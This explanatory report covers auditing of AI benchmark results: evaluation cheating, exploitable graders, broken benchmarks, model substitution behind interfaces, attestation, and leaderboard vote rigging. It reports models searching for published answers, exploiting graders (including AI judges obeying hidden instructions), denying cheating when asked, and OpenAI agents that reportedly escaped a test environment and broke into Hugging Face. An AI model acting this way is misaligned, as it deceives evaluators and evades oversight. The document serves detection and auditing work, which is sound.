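Chen and colleagues did not measure how many fabrications FabScore misses, but the Codex result allows a rough estimate. If Codex and Claude Code divided the same 30 papers into similar claims, and those papers contained at least 270 real mismatches, then Claude Code found at most about 53% of the mismatches. The 21.2% figure could therefore be much too low.

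Unverifiable claims also matter, because an author can change a likely verdict of "fabricated" to "unverifiable" by leaving out a file. An audit that reports only confirmed fabrications therefore rewards people for withholding code.

### Graders that can be fooled

A published score can match the code and the grader's marks exactly and still be undeserved if the model exploited a weakness in the grader. In 2026, researchers built an AI agent that searches evaluation code for such weaknesses. It confirmed 45 exploits across 13 widely used benchmarks, each with a working demonstration.

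In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, the same group (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a tool called BenchJack on ten agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, its demonstration exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. The flaws fall into eight classes. In some benchmarks, the agent shares an environment with the grader or can access the answers. In others, the grader relies on output that the agent can alter, or an AI judge follows instructions hidden in the answer it is marking.

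BenchJack maps how an evaluation works, scans it for flaws, then builds a demonstration and measures the score. It can also attack a benchmark, patch the flaws and attack again. On four benchmarks without fatal design faults, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%. These figures count only the exploits BenchJack could find, and a cleverer attacker might find more.

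These audits show what a model could do, so they aren't evidence that any particular published score is false. Finding that evidence requires reading the transcripts. For example, the developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, but outsiders found that in 24.4% of its runs the model had looked up the fix in the project's version history. The corrected score was 76.2%. The drop is much smaller than the share of runs with a lookup, which suggests that the model could have solved many of those problems anyway.

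### The Dreadnode study

The largest test of how much cheating affects one benchmark comes from the security company Dreadnode, in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 22 models web search and 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the player has to find a secret string. Each model attempted every task once under each of three sets of instructions, producing 1,518 transcripts. The researchers excluded 23 of these because one model had hardly acted.

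They counted it as cheating to search the web for a published solution or to look for the answer in the test system's own files, but they allowed searches for a general technique.

| Instructions | Attempts with cheating | Passes involving cheating | Pass rate | Pass rate without cheated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Cheating forbidden | 18.6% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 42.2% | 36.0% |
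| Forbidden, with a threat of automatic failure | 8.5% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 36.6% | 34.4% |

Without instructions, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but only two without cheating, so its score was five times what it would have been if only those two had counted.

The 26.1% probably understates what the models could do without cheating, because a pass counted as cheated if the model had searched for a solution, even if the search didn't help. Without a rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, eight of them cleanly. With the rule, it passed 20, all cleanly. For the 21 models with valid runs under both conditions, the overall pass rate barely changed (42.4% and 42.2%), while the clean rate rose from 26.9% to 36.0%. The clean rate with an explicit rule therefore seems to be a better estimate of ability than the clean rate without one.

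It is also debatable whether a model cheats when it uses a search tool that nobody told it not to use. Hamin and Edelman's definition counts this as cheating because the run no longer measures the intended skill. That definition is reasonable for deciding whether to trust a score, but it is less useful for judging the model's honesty. The better evidence on honesty is eight cases in which a model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

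Results for single models are noisy. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a difference of up to four tasks out of 23 could be due to chance. The blog version, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), reports that anti-cheating instructions backfired for four models, but according to the full paper, the increases in cheating can't be distinguished from noise.

### Why earlier audits found less

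Hamin and Edelman, at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs, while the Meerkat study found it in 3.4%. The rates differ partly because the 0.3% is a share of all attempts and the 3.4% is 16 of 464 successful ones. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 37.1% of successful attempts and 15.4% of all attempts without anti-cheating instructions. With matching denominators, Dreadnode's rate is about 50 times CAISI's and 11 times the Meerkat study's.

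Several other things differed:

- **What counted.** CAISI counted only cases in which cheating produced the solution, had people confirm each one, and called its figure a lower bound. Dreadnode counted any pass with a sign of cheating in its transcript, including a search that named the competition the puzzle came from.
- **The models.** CAISI used old logs. Only o3 and GPT-5 had solved Cybench tasks by finding answers online, in four cases altogether.
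- **The setup.** Dreadnode gave its agents dedicated search tools, whereas CAISI's agents had found walkthroughs with general programming tools. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may also have had default rules against cheating.
- **Failed attempts.** These don't affect the 37.1%, but they raise Dreadnode's figure for attempted cheating to a third of all tasks. CAISI had also found that failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. On Cybench, every model it checked had tried to guess an answer at least once, and no guess was ever right.

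To find out how much each difference matters, someone would have to mark all three sets of transcripts under one definition.

### Do newer models cheat less?

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results suggesting that some developers' newest models seldom cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the two companies' models had the seven lowest rates, and that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of tests.

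That would be a large change for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models cheated on 33.3% and 44.2% of tasks without instructions in Dreadnode's study. But the tests are too different to compare directly. Gray Swan also counts behaviour unrelated to scores, such as deleting another team's file to free up space. The improvement also doesn't extend to all models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and places several open-weight models among the worst.

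Logs are worth reading even when the average rate of cheating is low, because rare cases can be serious. According to the same article, in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Reviewing logs and measuring the reviewer's errors

People can't read every log. Dreadnode's transcripts contained about 168,000 messages, so Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed them in four stages:

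1. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and marked it as cheated or clean.
2. A program searched for suspicious patterns, such as the name of a competition in a web search. It was deliberately oversensitive.
3. The judge looked again at anything the program had flagged and the judge had not.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked the judge's less confident verdicts.

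The researchers added the pattern search because the judge tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. If the judge and the program both marked a transcript clean, that verdict was final, so the study can't show how often both missed cheating. The judge was also one of the 22 models tested and had the second-lowest cheating rate. That rate may well be accurate, but a second judge from another developer would be an easy way to check it.

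CAISI's tool uses three AI reviewers. Each assigns a score from 1 to 10 for its confidence that a transcript contains cheating, and CAISI reports cases with an average score of at least 5. CAISI recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much and refining their instructions as people check the flagged transcripts.

Checking flags by hand measures precision, but it can't reveal what the reviewer missed. One remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If a sample of 100 contains no cheating, the true share of unflagged transcripts with cheating could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Among 10,000 unflagged transcripts, that would be up to 300 missed cases.

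Researchers can also create transcripts in which they know whether the model cheated. Kouremetis and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, which alters coding tasks so that only a cheating solution can pass. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built programming tasks that are easy to cheat on and compared human review with three detectors: an AI judge, extra hidden tests, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Long hacking transcripts may be harder to judge. In another study that Kouremetis and colleagues cite, the best model was correct about 74% of the time when judging whether an agent's actions were risky.

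Once an auditor knows the reviewer's power s and false-positive rate f, the share of flagged transcripts r gives an estimate of the true share of cheating:

(r − f) / (s − f).

If a reviewer catches 70% of the transcripts that contain cheating and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, and it flags 10% of all transcripts, the estimated cheating rate is about 12%. If it flags only 3%, the estimate is 1.5%, and about two thirds of the flags are false. When cheating is rare, people have to check every flag before publishing a rate.

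A run log is better evidence of cheating than the model's own account. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked the models that had cheated in its cyber tests, most did not admit it (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that disavowed cheating strategies when asked but used such strategies during tests.

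### When the benchmark is at fault

A log may also show that the model did the task properly and the grader marked it wrong. Such grading errors were one reason OpenAI advised developers to stop relying on SWE-bench Verified, which it had introduced in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark. OpenAI gave this advice in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

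OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) explains that some tests required an unstated detail, such as a particular function name, while others checked for behaviour the task never mentioned. The answers had also leaked. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. The flawed tests lowered scores, and the leaked answers raised them.

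OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It notes that the pass rate of frontier models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 it audited those tasks, with five engineers reviewing each one that an initial check had flagged, and concluded that about 30% were broken. It then withdrew the recommendation, five months after making it.

If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% overall must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those may have had tests that were too lenient. A model could also have met unstated requirements because it remembered the original fix. Ganhotra mentions that OpenAI warned of evidence of memorisation on this benchmark on its launch page for GPT-5.5.

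AI can also do this kind of audit. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent looked for faults in the instructions, the test environment and the grading, and cited the files that supported each finding. It reported a major fault, one that should make the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety.

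The best test of this auditor used Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark whose maintainers had independently fixed 21 faults. The auditor found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. Only 58% of its findings matched one of the maintainers' fixes, but some of the others were real, since people fully confirmed eight of the 11 findings they checked on tasks the maintainers hadn't fixed. On two scientific benchmarks with expert lists of faults, between 41% and 50% of its findings fully matched a listed fault. The 25.7% figure is therefore rough and may be much too high.

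Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some rankings. Scores should rise if the removed tasks were unsolvable, but also if the auditor mistook difficult tasks for unsolvable ones. A developer who drops tasks should drop the same ones for every model and also publish the score on the full set.

### Cheating by the model and misreporting by the developer

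A transcript may show that the model cheated to pass a task, but whether the developer misreported the score depends on what its staff knew when they published it. If they had found the cheating and kept the score anyway, they misled readers. If the stored marks don't match the stored answers, the model may have done nothing wrong, and the auditor should ask who changed the records.

BenchJack's rules allow an exploit only if an ordinary agent could discover it and carry it out during the test. If someone builds the exploit into the agent beforehand, Wang, Li and colleagues treat that as cheating by the person. An auditor should check the transcripts for what the model did on its own, and the agent's code and prompts for what the developer set up in advance.

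Omissions are harder to judge. Kouremetis and colleagues read the documentation published by all seven developers in their study. Four developers evaluated hacking ability, and none of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic had reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, it excluded cheated attempts from its coding scores but did not report the same check for hacking tests. Its staff clearly knew how to do such a check, so it is fair to ask why they didn't report one. The omission isn't evidence of concealment, and the hacking scores may be sound if the agents had no way to look up the answers.

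### What an audit trail should contain

Ganhotra proposes a simple norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Such a trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did about leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. This mostly documents the benchmark. To check a particular score, an auditor also needs:

- the exact model version and the full evaluation setup, including the grader's version;
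- a transcript, final answer and mark for every attempt, including failed, interrupted and excluded ones;
- the grader's output for each item;
- the code that turns the marks into the published score;
- the method used to review transcripts, with its measured error rates, and the score with and without cheated passes.

The records have to identify individual tasks. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the conclusions of both its SWE-bench audits but not the label for each task. Without the labels, outsiders can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks or dispute the verdict on a particular task. They can check even less of an internal benchmark. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its own "Expert-SWE" test but disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how it was vetted.

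Transcripts of successful attempts contain the answers, so publishing them in full could put those answers into the training data of later models. A developer could instead publish the scores for each task and give the transcripts to an outside auditor.

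## Checking that the tested model is the released model

An auditor who has read every transcript may know how a model earned its score but not whether the developer released that same model. Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena, for example, was a customised version that differed from the released model. In the dispute over Reflection 70B, outsiders couldn't agree on which company's model they were testing.

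### The Reflection 70B case

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further trained to check its own answers. Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* quotes his claim that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". According to Air Street Press, the model was the top trending one on Hugging Face within a day.

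VentureBeat (2024) followed the next few days:

- 7 September: The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that the downloadable model only matched the older Llama 3 70B on MMLU and did much worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the weights. He said the files mixed several models, as The Decoder (2024) reported, and that the version on his company's servers did better.
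- 8 September: Artificial Analysis tested a private interface and got better results, though still below the announced scores. It couldn't verify which model was answering. A user of the social network X accused Shumer of fraud.
- 10 September: Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied training data and ran the interface, admitted that he couldn't reproduce the scores he had given Shumer.

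Meanwhile, users had reached the interface through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and concluded that the interface was forwarding their requests to Anthropic's Claude. Air Street Press writes that it then appeared to switch to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and finally a Llama model, before OpenRouter withdrew access.

Part of the evidence was that the interface skipped the word "Claude" in its answers. Other evidence came from the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Model families cut text differently, so if a user limits an answer to ten tokens, the point where it stops can reveal the family. In a Hugging Face thread opened by gileneo (2024), a defender of the model ran the public files and couldn't reproduce the odd behaviour. Others replied that this proved nothing about the interface, and might confirm that the public model and the one behind the interface were different.

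Nearly a month after the launch, Chaudhary published a post-mortem, which VentureBeat (2024) described in a second article. He blamed some inflated scores on a bug in the evaluation code that mishandled responses from an external interface. He also released weights, training data and code.

| Benchmark | Announced | Post-mortem |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | 91% | 89.02% |
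| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary could reproduce some of the strange answers but denied using Claude or filtering words. He said the interface ran on Glaive's machines and that Shumer had no access to its code or servers. Shumer later acknowledged that the model hadn't achieved the original scores, according to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024).

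The developers' own figures show that several announced scores were too high, and outside tests show that the first public files didn't perform as advertised. The forwarding to Claude remains an allegation based on what users saw. Training on text written by Claude could make a model call itself Claude, but it wouldn't change the model's tokenizer, so the tokenizer results are stronger evidence of forwarding if the screenshots are genuine. Nobody could repeat the users' tests after the interface changed. None of this establishes what Shumer or Chaudhary knew when they published the scores.

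### Comparing files

One Reddit user objected that a month was long enough to train a new model that would fit Chaudhary's explanation. If Chaudhary had published a hash of the private model's files in September, anyone could have checked whether the files in the post-mortem were the same. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single digit of the weights produces a completely different code.

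Different hashes don't prove that the models differ in any important way, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. If the hashes differ, investigators can compare the weights layer by layer. Further training usually leaves a model much closer to its starting point than to any other model. VentureBeat mentions that one such comparison suggested Reflection 70B came from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1 as announced.

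To show that a model file produced the published score, an investigator has to run the model and compare its answers with the per-item records. Even a perfect match between two files doesn't show this.

### Identifying a model from its answers

If the model is available only through an interface, the easiest test is to ask it which model it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually named their family and developer but gave reliable details about their size or version less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" was often enough to make a different model misidentify itself.

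Even with random sampling turned off, a service may not give exactly the same answers as a trusted copy of the same model, so exact matching is an unreliable check. When Cai and colleagues tried it with 100 prompts and two models, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Characteristic mistakes work better. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask about numerical facts so obscure that a model barely knows them, such as the length of a minor river might be. Some models give the same wrong number every time, and other models rarely share it. The method has three steps:

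1. Ask the official model to suggest such facts, and keep the questions it answers consistently under different settings.
2. Ask them again, and calculate a cautious upper limit on how often the official model disagrees with itself.
3. Ask the suspect service, and flag it if it disagrees significantly more often than that limit.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the official model disagreed with itself on about three of 224 questions (1.3%). The upper limit is then about 4.4%, and a service that answers every question is flagged only if it has at least 16 disagreements. In tests on 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same or a lower price class, with no false positives in 16 honest trials. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions had been prepared.

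For a closed model, these checks use the developer's own interface as the trusted copy. They can show that a reseller's service differs from it, but not that the developer evaluated the same model before release. To check that, an outsider would need the stored answers from the original evaluation.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole distributions of answers. The auditor sends each prompt several times to a trusted copy and to the suspect service. The similarity k of two answers is the share of positions at which they have the same character. The statistic, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

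MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are trusted answers to a prompt, y and y′ are suspect answers to the same prompt, and E stands for the average. Suppose two trusted answers agree at 30% of positions on average, and so do two suspect answers, but a trusted and a suspect answer agree at only 25%. The MMD is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10. If the services have the same distribution, its expected value is zero. To get a p-value, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled MMD is at least as large.

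With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, or 250 answers from each model, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. The altered models included watermarked ones, which leave a hidden pattern in their text, and quantised ones, which store their weights with fewer digits to save memory. The test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between similar Llama models.

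Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services for Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. One service's answers were about as far from Meta's model as those of an entirely different model. Still, the flags don't establish 11 substitutions, because quantisation or incorrectly implemented settings could produce them too. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say they shared no results with the companies before publication.)

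A dishonest service can avoid detection by using a substitute model for only some of its answers. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of answers from a quantised model with 80% from the original, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service. A service could also recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, so auditors need prompts that look like ordinary requests.

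### How honest services fail the tests

Many companies add hidden instructions, called system prompts, to each request. Fang and colleagues tested five models in six deployment settings, most of which gave the model a role such as customer support or medical triage. Model equality testing wrongly flagged 29 of 30 honest services. LLMmap, which identifies models from their answers to a fixed set of questions, flagged 19. Fang and colleagues' own method flagged none and caught all 60 substitutions. Independent researchers should repeat the comparison, because the people who ran it also invented the method that did best.

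Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for honest variation in advance. Their test requires the claimed model's weights:

1. Calculate how surprising each answer is to the claimed model, compared with a typical answer of its own, in standard deviations.
2. Adjust one setting, the sampling temperature, so that the average surprise across the whole batch is about zero. This removes most of the effect of honest differences, which shift all the answers together.
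3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
4. Flag the service if the count exceeds a limit based on 16 to 19 honest configurations of the model.

The false-positive rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 apparently honest services. The table shows the test's power to detect a service that claims to offer Qwen3.8-27B but answers 10% of requests with another model.

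| Substitute | Length of answers | 100 queries | 200 queries | 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | Up to 30 tokens | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | Up to 400 tokens | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | Up to 30 tokens | 53% | 83% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | Up to 30 tokens | 97% | 100% | 100% |

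Those results for the previous release came from a third-party provider. With the version on the developer's own platform, the test almost never detected the substitution in long answers, so even 400 queries don't guarantee a useful result. After Mei and colleagues calibrated model equality testing to tolerate the same honest configurations, it had no power against 10% substitution in the short-answer tests.

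The test's results depend heavily on its list of honest configurations. When the list omitted settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits. Even with the full list, a service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% to 99% of the time.

Whether flagging a quantised model counts as a false positive depends on what the developer claimed. Gao and colleagues wanted to detect quantisation, while Mei and colleagues included some quantised versions among the honest cases. If a developer publishes a score for the full-precision model but sells a quantised one, the difference matters to buyers even if the model's name is technically correct.

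Updates cause a similar problem, because a comparison with last month's answers will flag an honest new version. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect such changes with prompts for which a model's two most likely first words are almost tied. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.52 a year.

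Some interfaces also return the probabilities of the words they output, which can reveal a single additional training step. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned these probabilities, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025).

### Audits of resellers

Researchers often use unofficial resellers when the official service is expensive or unavailable in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 such services to 187 academic papers. They tested three services, each with eight models, and 11 of the 24 combinations failed an LLMmap identity check. For example, two services that claimed to offer GPT-5 gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

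In a controlled test with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. Fang and colleagues' results suggest the false-positive rate may be higher for real services with hidden instructions. Some of the 11 mismatches also make little commercial sense and could be classifier errors. One service appeared to supply GPT-4o in place of the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and another GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a model's identity without proving it, and that a mismatch doesn't establish the operator's intent.

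Passing an identity check doesn't guarantee correct scores either. All three services passed the check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% through them and 84% through Google. A benchmark alone could also easily miss a swapped model. GPT-4o mini from one service looked like Qwen2.5-7B, and those two models score within two points of each other on GPQA Diamond.

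Fang and colleagues audited 28 reseller services and flagged seven. Six of the seven claimed to offer Claude models, and two of those six were close to the threshold for flagging. On one platform, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed from the official answers 44% of the time. A failed attempt to reproduce a score through a reseller is therefore weak evidence against the developer, unless the tester has also checked the reseller.

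### Claude Fable 5 and disclosed switching

A developer can also openly serve two models under one name. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers screened every prompt for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so a tester who saved only the answers wouldn't notice it. Testers using the programming interface got a refusal and could either retry on Opus 4.8 or count the task as failed.

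Outside testers handled the replacement answers differently. Artificial Analysis included them, which made up about 8% of its Intelligence Index, and ranked Fable 5 first. Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If both figures come from the same runs, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score.

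Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 worked on alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the switch. ARC Prize refused to run its private test because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

The higher GPQA score reflects the performance a customer with the fallback would get, while the lower one reflects both Fable 5's knowledge and its refusals. Neither measures how well Fable 5 would have answered the blocked questions. A useful report gives both scores and the share of prompts the classifiers diverted. It also gives the test date, since Anthropic could adjust the classifiers at any time.

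### Attestation and cryptographic proofs

Statistical tests can only make a substitution more or less likely. Hardware attestation gives a more direct guarantee. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter:

1. The developer loads the weights, questions and evaluation code into the protected area.
2. The processor calculates their hashes, and the evaluation runs.
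3. The processor signs a record of the hashes and the result with a key from its manufacturer.
4. Outsiders check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the released model and the published code.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system of this kind that publishes the signed results in a public registry, with a prototype for Llama 3.1. The developer can keep the weights secret, and the benchmark's owner can keep the questions secret. Cai and colleagues found that protection reduced a small Llama model's tokens per second by 15% for a single request, but by only 3% with 64 requests at once. Persuading companies to offer such a system is harder than limiting the slowdown. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company that runs the model.

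A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights, then proves mathematically that a model with that hash gave the stated outputs. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing else about the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies this to benchmark results but warns that the time and computing resources needed grow sharply with model size.

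Proofs have become much faster. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. The prototype in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 206 seconds to commit to the weights of a language model and 41 to 59 seconds to prove a single pass through it. Anyone can then verify the proof in under half a second. But a model that writes out its answer needs one pass per token. At 50 seconds per pass, proving a 1,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 14 hours. Attestation is therefore more practical for most current benchmarks.

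Both methods certify that a particular model gave particular answers and, if they cover the grader, that those answers earned a particular score. A model that memorised the questions in training would still get a valid certificate, because the run was genuine. The certificate would also be valid if a developer tested 27 variants and certified only the luckiest. Reflection 70B's faulty evaluation code would have received a valid signature too, though outsiders could then have confirmed which code the developers ran and looked for the bug in it.

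## Detecting faked votes and popularity in open model communities

Attestation can certify which model produced a score, but not that the people praising the model are real. Anyone with enough sybil accounts can inflate a model's leaderboard votes, GitHub stars, and Hugging Face likes and downloads. They can also post invented testimonials, or falsely claim that they tried to reproduce a rival's score and failed.

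| What someone could fake | Who could gain | Evidence of real campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | Malware distributors, start-ups seeking investors, programmers seeking jobs | Strong: an open market and millions of suspected stars |
| Likes and downloads on Hugging Face | Malware distributors, model developers | One well-documented case |
| Votes on the Arena | Developers, and people who bet on the ranking | No confirmed case, but simulations suggest it could work |
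| Testimonials and replication posts | Developers and their rivals | Little beyond suspicion |

Written posts are the hardest to study. During the Reflection 70B dispute, strangers posted conflicting test results within days, but honest people could also have gotten conflicting results by testing different versions of the model.

### How votes become a ranking

According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes that people cast before they see the models' names count towards the ranking. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes by finding the scores s that maximise

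Σ log [1 / (1 + 10^((s_loser − s_winner)/400))].

The sum runs over all votes, and the expression in brackets is the probability of the result that the voter chose.

Extra votes change a model's score most when it has few votes. Suppose a new model has won half of its 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Another 100 votes in its favour would raise its score by about 32 points. If it already had 20,000 votes, the same 100 would add less than 2 points.

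A vote can also affect a model that wasn't in the battle, because the program fits all the scores together. If model A ranks just behind model B, a vote for a third model against B lowers B's score and may put A ahead.

### Simulated attacks

An attacker first has to work out which model wrote each anonymous answer, which is often possible because models differ in vocabulary and style. Three studies from late 2024 and early 2025 estimated what an attacker could then achieve.

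Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models and assumed that an attacker had cast some of them. With 10% adversarial votes, Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 21st to 17th and a Mistral model from 36th to 29th. A third model rose from 39th to 28th, but their table lists this as a gain of nine places, so one of its numbers must be wrong. Ten percent is a large share, since it would take 170,000 votes on a leaderboard with 1.7 million. Careless voters can also distort rankings. When 10% of the votes were random instead, one of the three models rose five places and another fell five.

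*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes simulations on about 1.7 million past votes. The simulated attacker recognised the target model 95% of the time and voted only when the attacker thought that model was in the battle. With 129 models and equal sampling, a given model appears in about 1.6% of battles, so the attacker has to start many battles for each useful vote.

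| Change in rank | Votes needed | Battles the attacker must start |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set of 1.7 million votes but let the attacker vote in every battle, including those without the target. With 20,000 new votes, about 1.3% of the simulated voting history, targets rose about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only for the target. According to the abstract, hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but the main experiments used 20,000.

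The ten-place gain applies only if the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to guess, and the average gain fell to three or five places, depending on how much voting data the attacker had. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the gain by only about one place.

These were simulations, so they show what could happen on a site with weak defences. In the only live test, in October 2024, Zhao and colleagues used a program to send 100 prompts to the Arena and got past its bot checks, but voted "tie" each time to avoid affecting the ranking. They also found that two models released two days later had each supplied 10% of the answers. An attacker promoting one of them would have encountered it about 13 times as often as if the Arena had sampled 129 models equally. Arena's current policy allows it to show new and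 leading models more often.

In early 2025, LMArena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. That is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a careful attacker would be hard to notice. An anonymous Reddit user claimed to have made money by manipulating votes and betting on the result. LMArena disputed this, and outsiders can't check either account.

There is at least a financial motive to fake votes. DeFi Rate reports that the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket will settle bets using the Arena's text leaderboard on 31 December 2026. A similar bet in 2025 drew $447,000 of trading from 531 people, according to Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31*.

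A sudden change at the top of a leaderboard is poor evidence of manipulation. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research which found that removing less than 0.3% of the ratings is enough to change the leader on most such platforms. The gap between the top models is so small that the leader can change without an attack.

### How well the defences work

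*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* gives a formula for the cost of an attack:

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per action) + (cost of learning to identify the target).

Here N is the number of actions, m is the number the site allows per account, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The last term was about $440 in the experiments, which is nearly the whole cost when there are no defences.

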